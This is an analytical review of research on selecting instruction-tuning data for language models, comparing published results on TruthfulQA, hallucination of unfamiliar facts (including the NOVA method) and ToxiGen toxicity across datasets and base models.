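*Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that low-rated data made models more truthful than high-rated data did, so its quality ratings did not identify the data that makes models truthful. The researchers pooled 300,932 examples from Alpaca, Flan v2, OpenAssistant, WizardLM and Dolly. GPT-4o-mini rated each example for rarity, complexity and informativeness and gave it an overall score, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 5. They trained models on 131,247 examples with scores of 3 to 5, and on 123,786 examples with scores of 0 to 2.

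Low-rated data gave higher TruthfulQA scores than high-rated data on both base models, 43.7 against 39.2 on Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 44.3 against 41.8 on Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU, the exam test, high-rated data gave the higher scores, 58.4 against 47.5 on Mistral and 62.3 against 52.7 on Llama. Training on low-rated data also left both models more than 11 points below their untuned MMLU scores.

A model can therefore score much lower on knowledge tests and still gain on TruthfulQA. This result doesn't fit Ren and colleagues' objection that TruthfulQA mostly measures general capability, although their argument concerned the multiple-choice form and Yang and colleagues used written answers. The gaps of 4.5 and 2.5 points come from single training runs, so the safest reading is that high ratings did not visibly improve truthfulness.

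Yang and colleagues also had each selector pick 54,888 examples from the low-rated pool. The table gives the TruthfulQA scores.

| Training data | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 32.9 |
| Random | 42.0 | 38.0 |
| AlpaGasus | 48.5 | 44.1 |
| IFD | 43.8 | 46.7 |
| Superfiltering | 40.7 | 43.8 |
| Deita | 39.9 | 43.3 |
| LESS | 46.2 | 40.5 |
| Entire low-rated pool | 43.7 | 44.3 |

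Eight of the ten selector scores are above random. But on Llama, the random subset scored 6.3 points below the full pool it came from, which suggests an unlucky draw or training run. Only IFD scored higher than the full pool on Llama. On Mistral, AlpaGasus and LESS scored higher than the full pool, and IFD matched it.

The experiment also gives a rare measure of how much the training seed matters. Yang and colleagues' own method uses GPT-4o-mini to merge low-rated examples into new ones instead of selecting examples. They trained Mistral twice on the merged data, changing only the seed, and reported a mean TruthfulQA score of 49.4 with a standard deviation of 9.0. The two scores were therefore about 12.7 points apart, at roughly 43 and 56. The other seven pairs of runs on the two models had standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.9. Large jumps seem uncommon, but every selector score in the table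 comes from a single run, so the table can't show which scores, if any, are affected.

The names in the table also hide some differences from the original methods:

- **AlpaGasus:** 55,530 examples in the low-rated pool shared the highest rating, so Yang and colleagues kept a random 54,888 of them. The subset consists of the best-rated examples among those with poor ratings, which is a long way from AlpaGasus's usual selection.
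- **Deita:** The published quality model gave a score of 3 to every single-turn example. For those examples, only complexity and diversity could affect the choice.
- **LESS:** The researchers selected a separate training set for each benchmark. The scores of 46.2 and 40.5 come from models trained on data chosen to match TruthfulQA examples, an advantage that the general quality scores did not have.

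Even choosing data specifically for TruthfulQA may not help much. RDS+ also selects data using examples of the target task. Mistral scored 41.1 and Llama 43.6 when trained on the subsets it selected for TruthfulQA, but they reached 43.4 and 46.6 on the same test with subsets it selected for other benchmarks.

A high TruthfulQA score also doesn't require careful answers in the training data. Yang and colleagues checked 30 of their merged examples by hand, and 12 failed the check for faithful and consistent answers. Models trained on the merged data still scored higher on TruthfulQA than models trained on the low-rated originals, though the caveat about seeds applies to the Mistral result. An answer can be unfaithful to its source and still be true, but these failures are a reason not to treat the score as a measure of the data's accuracy.

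### DS2 and errors in the ratings

AlpaGasus and similar selectors rely on a language model's ratings, which contain errors. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the question is which part of Donald Trump's body a gunshot injured in 2024, and the response is that he has not been shot. GPT-4 rated this false answer 5 out of 5, while a human rated it 1. A rating model whose knowledge stops before July 2024 cannot catch the error. The example is a little puzzling, since the five datasets in the pool date from 2023 or earlier, but it illustrates a real weakness.

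Their method, DS2, tries to correct such ratings without any human scores. It assumes that an example and its two nearest neighbours by text embedding have the same true score. If an example is rated 5 and both neighbours are rated 2, at least one of the ratings is probably wrong.

The principle is easiest to follow with only two possible scores, 0 and 1. Let $p$ be the share of examples whose true score is 0, $e_{01}$ the chance that the rater gives such an example a 1, and $e_{10}$ the chance that it gives a true 1 a 0. If the rater's errors on neighbouring examples are independent, the chances that one, two or three neighbours all receive a 1 are

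$$\begin{aligned}P(1)&=p\,e_{01}+(1-p)(1-e_{10})\\P(1,1)&=p\,e_{01}^2+(1-p)(1-e_{10})^2\\P(1,1,1)&=p\,e_{01}^3+(1-p)(1-e_{10})^3\end{aligned}$$

A program can count how often each pattern occurs in the data. These counts give three equations in three unknowns, so the program can solve for the error rates if the ratings are better than chance. With six possible scores, the calculation is longer but works the same way.

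The error rates show how many ratings are likely to be wrong, but not which ones. If $N_i$ examples have a rating of $i$, the expected number of errors among them is

$$\tilde N_i\approx N_i\left(1-\frac{P(\text{rated }i\mid\text{truly }i)\,P(\text{truly }i)}{P(\text{rated }i)}\right)$$

DS2 ranks the examples by how well their ratings agree with their neighbours' ratings and changes the ratings that agree least. If the formula gave 300 errors among 1,000 examples rated 5, the 300 with the poorest agreement would be candidates for a new score. Because scores of 5 are rare, this procedure would lower too many good examples towards the common score of 3, so Pang and colleagues limited the number of changes. DS2 then selects the highest-rated examples first, starting with those furthest from their neighbours when ratings are equal.

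This correction is poorly suited to finding falsehoods. Two answers that differ in one date or one "not" can lie close together in the embedding space even though one is true and the other false. Pang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that their ratings cover rarity and informativeness as well as correctness, and that averaging over many neighbours reduces the effect of exceptions. With the first reply, they defend the correction as a way to estimate general quality but largely concede that it is weak at detecting falsehoods.

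Their rating prompt asks only about rarity, complexity and informativeness, plus an overall rating. In one case, GPT-4o-mini rated two correct answers about the colour of Mars. It gave a 2 to "Rusty Red" and a 5 to a full sentence explaining that Mars is called the Red Planet because of its reddish colour.

### How far the score moves with the rating model

Pang and colleagues used the same five source datasets as Yang and colleagues, but selected 10,000 examples from the full pool of 300,000. They tested three base models and averaged three draws for the random baseline. Where a table cell has three TruthfulQA scores, they correspond to ratings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, in that order.

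| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 30.2 | 28.4 |
| Random | 39.1 | 36.7 | 41.8 |
| LESS | 39.0 | 34.8 | 38.2 |
| AlpaGasus | 42.4 / 42.6 / 45.8 | 36.4 / 36.7 / 35.6 | 41.2 / 41.0 / 41.9 |
| Deita | 35.3 / 50.1 / 50.3 | 37.1 / 35.6 / 40.0 | 36.4 / 44.7 / 41.1 |
| DS2 | 45.4 / 50.3 / 53.9 | 37.8 / 37.9 / 40.3 | 44.9 / 43.8 / 50.9 |
| Full pool | 42.0 | 43.5 | 36.2 |

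The AlpaGasus and Deita rows use ratings from Pang and colleagues' prompt instead of the original scores, so these results do not reflect AlpaGasus's own prompt, which asks about accuracy.

Changing the rating model can matter more than changing the selector. On Llama-3.1-8B, Deita-style selection scored 35.3 with Llama's ratings, 3.8 points below random selection, and 50.1 with GPT-4o-mini's, 11 points above it. A study that used only one rating model could therefore report either that Deita-style selection harms truthfulness or that it greatly improves it.

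Correcting the ratings did not make TruthfulQA scores more stable. Pang and colleagues tested the correction with three selectors, three rating models and two base models, and the score rose in 12 of the 18 comparisons. On Mistral, it rose in eight of nine, with an average gain of 2.6 points across all nine. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose in four of nine, and the average change was close to zero. For DS2 on Llama-3.1-8B, the TruthfulQA gap between the best and worst rating models widened from 3.3 to 8.5 points after correction, although the average over all five benchmarks improved with every rating model.

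Correcting the ratings can't account for most of DS2's lead on Llama-3.1-8B, because DS2 scored 48.2 to 51.5 without the correction, well above the random baseline of 39.1. AlpaGasus, which used the same uncorrected ratings but had no preference for unusual examples, scored 42.4 to 45.8. This suggests that diversity may contribute to the lead, but the pattern is weaker on the other models. On Mistral, selecting the most unusual examples without any quality rating scored 41.7, higher than any version of DS2, and the full pool scored higher still.

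The amount of data matters too. With only 1,000 examples selected by DS2, Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.4, 29.1 or 14.3, depending on the rating model. All three scores are below the untuned model's, and below the 32.1 it reached with LIMA's 1,000 hand-picked examples. Mistral scored 30.7 to 34.0 with DS2 at this size, close to its 33.3 with LIMA.

Pang and colleagues also measured win rates, which did not track TruthfulQA scores. GPT-4o-mini compared each tuned Mistral model with the one trained on the full pool, with a tie counting as half a win. AlpaGasus with GPT-4o-mini's ratings won 81.7% and random selection won 55.6%, yet both scored 36.7 on TruthfulQA, about 7 points below the full-pool model. Using GPT-4o-mini as both rater and judge probably raised AlpaGasus's win rate, which was only 63% to 65% with the other two rating models.

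### Whether any selector has a consistent effect

LESS scored 0.1 to 3.6 points below random selection on all three base models in Pang and colleagues' study, but 2.5 and 4.2 points above it on the two models in Yang and colleagues' study. The choice of target examples may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues selected data for TruthfulQA itself, while Pang and colleagues say only that they used a specific validation set.

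AlpaGasus-style ratings beat random selection on Llama-3.1-8B in both studies, by 3 to 7 points. On Mistral, they gave no gain in one study and a gain of 6.5 points in the other. On Llama-2-7B, the difference was never more than 1 point. Whether Deita beats random selection depends on the base model in its developers' results and on the rating model in Pang and colleagues' results. It also depends on the base model in Yang and colleagues' results, where Deita scored 2.1 points below random selection on Mistral and 5.3 points above it on Llama.

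IFD has a better record, but the evidence is limited. On TruthfulQA, it beat random selection by 1.8 and 8.7 points on the two models Yang and colleagues used, but on both models it had the lowest average of any selector across all five benchmarks. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares IFD, Superfiltering and other methods with its own selector, ADG, at 10,000 examples, using three datasets and two models and averaging every result over five seeds. ADG samples five answers to each instruction and selects instructions whose answers differ widely and in several ways.

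In these six settings, IFD beat random selection in five, and Superfiltering and ADG in all six. Most of the gains were below 3 points, but IFD gained 9.6 points with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a dataset of step-by-step reasoning. The scores are averages of TruthfulQA and MMLU, so a gain could come mainly from MMLU. The two tests moved in opposite directions when Yang and colleagues compared low-rated and high-rated data, so the average is a poor measure of either. Both models were already aligned before this training, so the results may not apply to base models.

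DS2 has the most consistent record. It beat random selection in all nine of Pang and colleagues' comparisons, by 1.1 to 14.8 points. In Yang and colleagues' study, it scored 44.1 on Mistral and 44.8 on Llama, 2.1 and 6.8 points ahead of random selection. These eleven results share only five random baselines, so they are closer to five independent tests. If DS2 were no better than random selection, it would win all five about 3% of the time.

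These results are suggestive, but Pang and Wei co-wrote both papers, and the first paper used TruthfulQA while developing and presenting DS2. Some of the leads, especially on Mistral, are small enough that the choice of questions or the training seed could explain them. A test by another team, with several seeds and a new pool of data, would be much stronger evidence.

### Length, source and hedging

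Response length might explain the differences between selectors, since the ratings reward informativeness. Both studies included a baseline that keeps the longest examples. In Pang and colleagues' results, it beat random selection by 2.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B but lost by 2.3 on Mistral and 5.4 on Llama-2-7B. In Yang and colleagues' results, it beat random selection by 1.5 points on Mistral and 7.8 on Llama. Length alone therefore doesn't reliably raise the score, and it can't explain DS2's much larger lead in Pang and colleagues' study, where DS2 scored up to 53.9 on Llama-3.1-8B and the longest examples scored 41.4. On Llama in Yang and colleagues' study, though, keeping the longest examples produced a higher score than AlpaGasus, Deita, LESS or DS2.

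The source of the examples may matter more than their length. DS2 selected 60% to 70% of its examples from WizardLM, which makes up a third of the pool. ChatGPT wrote WizardLM's responses, which are on average more than 12 times as long as those in Flan v2.

A separate experiment by Pang and colleagues suggests that this shift could raise TruthfulQA scores by itself. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on either the 10,000 most unusual or the 10,000 least unusual examples from a single dataset. The multiple-choice MC2 scores were, respectively, 48.1 and 46.6 for WizardLM, 41.7 and 38.6 for Flan v2, and 40.6 and 40.2 for Alpaca. The lower WizardLM score is 4.9 points above the best score from the other datasets, while the choice of examples within a dataset changed the score by at most 3.1 points. A selector could therefore gain several points just by taking more examples from WizardLM. A random baseline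 with the same mix of sources would test this, but neither study included one.

The source of the data can't fully explain the results. Yang and colleagues used the same rating prompt and datasets, so their high-rated data should also contain a large share of WizardLM, yet training on it gave lower TruthfulQA scores than training on their low-rated data.

Hedging is harder to rule out. Both studies had models write their answers, used one judge model for truthfulness and another for informativeness, and multiplied the two rates. This product differs from the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. If a model replies "I have no comment" to half the questions and gives false answers to the other half, half its answers are truthful and half are informative, so the product is 25% even though no answer is both.

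More generally, suppose that a model declines a share $h$ of the questions, chosen at random, and is right on a share $a$ of those it answers. If every refusal counts as truthful but uninformative, the score is

$$S=(1-h)\,\big(h+(1-h)a\big)$$

A model that answers every question and is right 30% of the time scores 30. If it declines 29% of the questions, its score rises to almost 36, although the share of answers that are both true and informative falls from 30% to 21%. Declining some questions therefore raises the score of a model that is right less than half the time. This could account for several of the small differences on Mistral.

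Less hedging could also explain larger gains. A model that is right on half of the questions it answers scores 50 if it answers all of them and 39 if it declines 47% of them. On Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o-mini's ratings, DS2 scores close to 50 and random selection close to 39, so DS2 might have made the model more accurate or only more willing to answer. Frequent declining could also explain the score of 4.4 with 1,000 examples, which a model with the same 50% accuracy would get by declining about 95% of the questions. The standard TruthfulQA prompt makes it easy to decline, because one of its six example answers is "I have no comment".

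Scores above 50 are more informative because, under the same assumptions, a model that is wrong on most of the questions it answers cannot score above 50, however much it hedges. DS2's best score, 53.9, therefore implies accuracy of at least 50% on the questions the model answered. Pang and colleagues report only the product of the two rates for each model, so we don't know how accurate the random baseline was, or how much of the gain came from accuracy and how much from answering more often.

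## Hallucination and whether the model already knows the training facts

A training response can be true and well written and still make a model less truthful. Suppose an instruction asks where Benedict is, and the response is "Hubbard County". A model that didn't learn this fact in pretraining has no basis for choosing that county over any other, but training on the example makes it more likely to name one anyway. After many such examples, it may give specific answers whether or not it knows them. Researchers call the resulting false statements hallucinations. TruthfulQA mostly tests common misconceptions, so the comparisons above are only weak evidence about how often models invent details.

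Experiments support this argument, and selecting examples that the model already knows has improved factual accuracy. Selecting by quality alone has done much less.

### Experiments with known and unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first measured what a base model, PaLM 2-S, already knew. They asked it questions drawn from Wikidata, each with ten different sets of four solved examples. For each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They called a fact Unknown if all 170 were wrong, HighlyKnown if the most probable answer was right with all ten sets, and MaybeKnown if it was right with only some sets. About 36% of the questions were Unknown.

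They then trained the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. The model learned these facts more slowly than the others. If training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 epochs, removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, when the model had memorised everything, the Unknown examples did clear harm. A regression summarises the effect on test accuracy, in percent:

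$$\text{Accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the dataset, and the two $N$s count the known and Unknown training examples that the model has learned to answer. Learning an Unknown fact lowers accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raises it. The model also lost facts it had known well. After 50 epochs on Unknown examples alone, it answered only 55.8% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly, down from 95.6% at the best stopping point.

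Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model does with questions it can't answer. They argue that it learns one good guess for all of them, namely the distribution of responses that minimises the total loss on the unfamiliar training examples $D_{\text{unf}}$:

$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_P\sum_{(x,s)\in D_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s)$$

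where $s$ is the training response to question $x$. To test this, they trained Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions and made the answers to the unfamiliar ones half B and half C. On new questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on more accurate responses makes a model more accurate. They had Llama-2-7B write biographies both from memory and with retrieved documents, then scored them with FActScore, the percentage of a text's individual claims that a reference source supports. Retrieval raised the score from 39.1 to 55.4. But a model tuned on the retrieval-based biographies scored 35.7, while one tuned on the biographies written from memory scored 37.9. That gap is small, but a model given preference training to favor the retrieval-based biographies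 over its own scored only 23.5.

With the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, Lin and colleagues replaced the human-written responses to factual instructions with the model's own and kept the human responses to everything else. The biography score rose from 44.7 to 49.5, and the win rate against the model trained on human responses was 51.2%. On another set of factual instructions, the score barely changed, from 54.4 to 54.2.

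Instruction tuning typically lasts only a few epochs, but that can be long enough to cause the harm that Gekhman and colleagues found. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found harm after three epochs of tuning Llama-3.1-8B on LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers full of niche facts. Using all of LFRQA instead of a tenth of it lowered the share of true claims in the model's biographies from 56.5% to 50.2%. When they first removed the claims that the model was least certain of, more data made it more truthful. Removing these claims also made the model less helpful, because the niche facts had taught it to give detailed answers.

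### Why learning new facts damages old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. There was no such fall when the training set contained only known facts.

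Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the model was just learning to guess, in which case the subject of the new facts shouldn't matter. They trained models on invented facts about places with either plausible names, such as "Bergadena", or random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Training with plausible names made the models forget facts about real places, while random labels caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. They conclude that a new fact interferes with stored facts that have similar internal representations. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding by Sun and colleagues that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

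Kaplan and colleagues were explaining errors on questions that the model used to get right, so their account doesn't refute that of Kang and colleagues, who were mainly explaining errors on questions it could never answer. An unfamiliar training example could cause both kinds of error.

### How NOVA measures familiarity

*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NOVA, a data selection method based on these findings. Before any tuning, the base model writes ten responses to each instruction. The selection score depends on whether these responses agree with one another and with the response in the dataset.

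To measure agreement among the ten, a program takes the model's internal activations at the last token of each response, which gives ten vectors of length $d$. It treats them as draws from a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and computes the entropy:

$$F_{\text{ins}}(q)=\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma+\tfrac d2(\log 2\pi+1)$$

Responses with similar meanings should have similar vectors and a low $F_{\text{ins}}$, which suggests that the model has a settled answer. In practice, a program has to add a small constant to $\Sigma$ or do something equivalent, because ten vectors with thousands of dimensions always give a determinant of zero.

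The model could still have settled on a different answer from the one in the dataset. NOVA therefore uses a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. Two responses count as equivalent if each implies the other, and the program groups the ten responses accordingly. It then finds the group that best matches the dataset's response $r$ and computes

$$F_{\text{res}}(r)=\frac{k_{\text{target}}}{10}$$

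where $k_{\text{target}}$ is the number of responses in that group. If nine of the ten put Paris in France, the response "France" scores 0.9. If none puts Benedict in Hubbard County, "Hubbard County" scores 0. The familiarity score is the ratio

$$F_{\text{familiarity}}(q,r)=\frac{F_{\text{res}}(r)}{F_{\text{ins}}(q)}$$

In early experiments, selecting by familiarity alone reduced hallucination but made the model worse at following instructions, so Si and colleagues added a quality score from a reward model. They trained the reward model on 3,751 Alpaca examples that language experts had revised for fluency, accuracy and coherence, using the amount of revision as the measure of quality. NOVA ranks all examples by familiarity and by quality, averages the two ranks and keeps the top 5%, 10% or 15%.

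Familiarity in this sense depends on more than knowledge of facts. In Alpaca, the most familiar example asks for the opposite of "assured", with the response "Doubtful". The least familiar asks for five songs for a summer party. After the quality score is added, the lowest-ranked example asks how to impress a customer. Neither low-ranked example depends on obscure facts, but both have many good answers, so the model's ten sampled answers are unlikely to match the one in the dataset. NOVA probably discards many open-ended tasks along with the unfamiliar facts.

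### NOVA's results

Si and colleagues compared NOVA with IFD, CaR and Nuggets. CaR combines a quality score with diversity, and Nuggets keeps examples that help the model with other tasks when included in its prompt. Si and colleagues did not test AlpaGasus or include a random baseline.

The table shows LLaMA-3-8B's results with 5% of the data, about 2,600 examples. Alpaca-GPT4 is a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4. The biography scores are FActScores for 500 people, and the MT-Bench scores, here out of 100, cover only the first turn of each conversation.

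| Training data | Biographies, Alpaca | MT-Bench, Alpaca | Biographies, Alpaca-GPT4 | MT-Bench, Alpaca-GPT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 42.4 | 51.9 | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| IFD | 48.1 | 60.1 | 46.7 | 65.0 |
| CaR | 47.9 | 56.6 | 46.9 | 65.4 |
| Nuggets | 48.2 | 60.0 | 47.2 | 66.2 |
| NOVA | 50.3 | 60.5 | 50.5 | 64.6 |
| NOVA, quality score only | – | – | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| NOVA, familiarity score only | – | – | 55.6 | 48.6 |

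NOVA had the best biography score of the four selectors at all three data sizes, on both datasets. The same was true when Si and colleagues repeated the Alpaca experiment with LLaMA-1 and Qwen-2. In these twelve comparisons, it beat the next-best selector by 1.0 to 3.4 points. With 5% of the data, it also led on LongFact, which asks for long descriptions of objects and concepts. On MT-Bench it was about level with the other selectors on Alpaca and slightly behind them on Alpaca-GPT4.

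Much of the gain over the full dataset may be unrelated to familiarity. On Alpaca, NOVA gained 7.9 points, while the other three selectors, which don't measure familiarity, gained 5.5 to 5.8. A likely reason is that a model trained on 2,600 examples has fewer new facts to learn than one trained on 52,000. The biography scores fit this explanation, since IFD's fell from 48.1 with 5% of the data to 43.2 with 10% and 42.2 with 15%.

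The last two rows of the table are better evidence for familiarity, because they use the same amount of data. Adding the familiarity score to the quality score raised the biography result from 43.7 to 50.5, and the familiarity score alone gave 55.6. A further test also supports familiarity. When Si and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, all ten responses were identical, so their agreement carried no information. NOVA's score then fell to 43.6, almost the same as with the quality score alone.

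FActScore is a percentage, so a model can also raise it by making fewer and safer claims. This doesn't explain NOVA's lead over the full dataset, because NOVA's biographies contained slightly more claims (33.8 against 32.0 on Alpaca-GPT4). The comparison with IFD is less clear, because IFD's biographies averaged 39.2 claims, of which roughly 18 were true and 21 false, while NOVA's had about 17 of each. NOVA's biographies therefore had about four fewer false claims and one fewer true claim. Brevity probably explains more of the familiarity-only model's score, since its training data favours answers like "Doubtful" and its MT-Bench score is very low.

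### Keeping unfamiliar examples

Removing unfamiliar questions loses a chance to teach the model when to admit ignorance. Gekhman and colleagues instead kept the Unknown training questions and replaced their answers with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while a model tuned without this change answered every question and got 43.0% right. Wrong answers therefore fell from 57% to about 22% of all questions, and right answers fell from 43% to about 36%.

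The "I don't know" label has to go on training questions that are unfamiliar to the model. Kang and colleagues compared a model trained this way with one trained to say "I don't know" equally often, but to random questions. Only the first model said it more often as test questions became less familiar.

Long answers are harder to relabel because they usually mix familiar and unfamiliar claims. Wu and colleagues left these answers intact and added a closing note listing the claims the model was uncertain of. The tuned models learned to write these notes, but their balanced accuracy at identifying their own false claims was only 50% to 55%, where 50% is chance. Even an ideal cut-off on the underlying uncertainty measure would have reached only about 62%.

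Developers now use this kind of data. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states that adding examples of hedging and refusal, chosen to minimise hallucinations, improved factuality metrics without lowering other scores.

Developers can also change the training instead of the data. Kaplan and colleagues tuned a small Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples and tested it on facts it had known beforehand. With ordinary tuning, accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak. Adding a penalty for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model cut the loss to 1.7 points and slightly raised the AlpacaEval score. Updating only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, reduced the loss to 0.9 points but made the model somewhat less helpful. Developers who train in these ways may have less need to filter out unfamiliar facts.

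### Whether quality and difficulty scores favour unfamiliar facts

IFD could favour unfamiliar facts because it gives high scores to responses that the instruction makes only slightly more probable. If a model has learned where Paris is, the question makes "France" far more probable, and the example gets a low score. If it hasn't learned where Benedict is, the question makes "Hubbard County" only a little more probable, so the example gets a high score and counts as useful training data.

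Quality ratings could have a similar effect by rewarding detail. Wu and colleagues point to a response in LIMA's hand-picked data that cites a 2009 paper on the movement of glial cells in the brain, which a base model is unlikely to know. ChatGPT or GPT-4 may recognise such a detail as correct, but the smaller model trained on it may not.

Si and colleagues claim that high-quality data contains more unfamiliar knowledge, but they did not measure this. None of these studies compares the number of unfamiliar facts in a high-scoring subset with the number in a random one. The comparison seems feasible, because Kaplan and colleagues have used a language model to find factual examples in Alpaca and then tested which facts a model knew.

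The indirect evidence is mixed. When Wu and colleagues added LIMA to a tenth of LFRQA, helpfulness rose from 22.1 to 34.7 and the share of true claims in biographies fell from 56.5% to 51.0%. This fits the theory, although LIMA's examples were chosen by people rather than by a selection score. But in 11 of Si and colleagues' 12 comparisons, models trained on IFD-selected data had higher biography scores than the full-data model. Stories, which contain few facts of any kind, also often get high IFD scores.

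Selecting for uncertainty does not necessarily add unfamiliar facts, and can even reduce the share of factual questions. ADG prefers instructions with divergent answers, the opposite of NOVA's preference. When Li and colleagues sorted ADG's selections from Alpaca-GPT4 by type of task, they found a higher proportion of mathematics and multiple-choice decisions than in the full dataset, and a lower proportion of knowledge-heavy prompts.

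These experiments support selecting data by familiarity to improve factuality, combined with a quality score to preserve helpfulness. The evidence for NOVA comes from one team, but Lin and colleagues and Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction by rewriting responses to fit what the model knew. Unlike a quality rating, familiarity depends on the model as well as the example. The same correct answer could be safe training data for a 70-billion-parameter model and harmful for a 7-billion-parameter one, so developers would have to recompute familiarity scores for each base model.

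The most familiar examples may not be the best for training. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, training only on HighlyKnown facts gave 40.5% accuracy, while training only on MaybeKnown facts gave 43.6%. Most of the gain came from test facts that the model had recalled only some of the time before training. NOVA's familiarity score favours the facts that a model recalls most consistently, so selecting by it may leave out some of the most useful examples.

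## Toxicity in base models tuned on curated datasets

A tuned model's toxicity depends heavily on who or what wrote its training responses. In 2023, models tuned on responses from ChatGPT or GPT-4 usually did far better on ToxiGen than models tuned on other data, even though the datasets had no deliberate safety examples. This is probably because ChatGPT and GPT-4 refuse some requests, and those refusals end up in the training data. A selector could keep or discard them, but hardly anyone has measured toxicity after quality selection.

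### Toxicity by training dataset

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA base models on twelve instruction datasets. They had each model continue 500 hateful ToxiGen prompts per minority group. The untuned models received the prompts without a chat format and stopped at the first line break, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those of the tuned models.

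The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations for nine of the models at each size. The last column is the AlpacaEval win rate against text-davinci-003.

| Training data | Source of the responses | Toxic, 7B | Toxic, 13B | Win rate, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.4 | 82.6 | – |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 5.0 |
| Flan V2 | Older language-processing datasets | 77.5 | 61.4 | 3.2 |
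| Dolly | People | 72.1 | 78.9 | 13.7 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 63.2 | 58.1 | 21.9 |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 77.2 | 41.2 | 21.9 |
| Open Assistant | People | 39.2 | 5.2 | 58.1 |
| ShareGPT | Various chatbots | 5.5 | 2.5 | 70.5 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 63.1 |

The most informative comparison is between Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca, which pair the same instructions with different responses. Replacing text-davinci-003's responses with GPT-4's cut toxicity by 57 to 59 points. GPT-4's responses are also two and a half times as long, so we can't tell from this pair whether the refusals or the general style reduced toxicity.

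The three datasets with the highest win rates also produced the least toxic models and, at 13B, the highest TruthfulQA scores. Choosing among these datasets by helpfulness alone would therefore have produced a fairly non-toxic model by luck. Choosing the most helpful examples within Alpaca might not have the same effect, because text-davinci-003 wrote all of Alpaca's responses.

Baize shows that training on ChatGPT's responses does not guarantee low toxicity. The dataset consists of conversations ChatGPT held with itself, which probably gave it few reasons to refuse anything. Human-written data such as Open Assistant can also produce low toxicity, but other data can easily dilute the effect. The 13B model's toxicity was 5.2% after tuning on Open Assistant alone, but 76.9% after tuning on a mixture of human-written datasets in which Open Assistant made up 14% of the examples.

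Each result comes from a single training run, and some results differ a lot between model sizes. Chance variation in the prompts can't explain the 34-point gap between the two Open Assistant models, because a test with thousands of prompts has a sampling error of less than a point. Either model size has a large effect or results vary widely between training runs.

### The effect of the mixture and the base model

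Results from the successor project, Tulu 2, appear to show that curation reduces toxicity. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced their first mixture of about 490,000 examples with a more carefully chosen one of about 326,000. For example, they kept only the highest-rated Open Assistant conversations and added LIMA. Toxicity fell from 39.9% with the old mixture to 7.0% with the new one on Llama-2-7B, and from 18.7% to 1.7% on the 13B model. On the 70B model, it was at most 0.5% with either mixture.

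But the new mixture also contains less Flan and more text from chatbots. ShareGPT and GPT4-Alpaca made up about 45% of the old mixture. Together with WizardLM and the GPT-4 answers from OpenOrca, they make up about 59% of the new one. This change of sources could explain the entire drop in toxicity.

Toxicity also depends on the base model. In earlier work, Wang and colleagues tuned first-generation LLaMA on the old mixture, and toxicity was 10.6% at 7B and 0.1% at 13B. With Llama-2, a better base model by most measures, the same mixture resulted in toxicity of 39.9% at 7B and 18.7% at 13B. Neither paper explains the increase. A selector that appears safe on one base model may therefore lead to much higher toxicity on another.

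A model can have a high win rate and still be highly toxic. Ivison and colleagues measured a win rate of 86.3% and toxicity of 64.0% for Zephyr-Beta, a chat model built on Mistral-7B. Their own 7B model had a lower win rate, 73.9%, but toxicity of only 7.0%. Zephyr's last training stage used UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferred and rejected answers. When Ivison and colleagues gave their model the same kind of training on the same dataset, its toxicity fell to 0.5%. Zephyr's toxicity therefore probably comes from its base model or its earlier instruction data, not from UltraFeedback alone.

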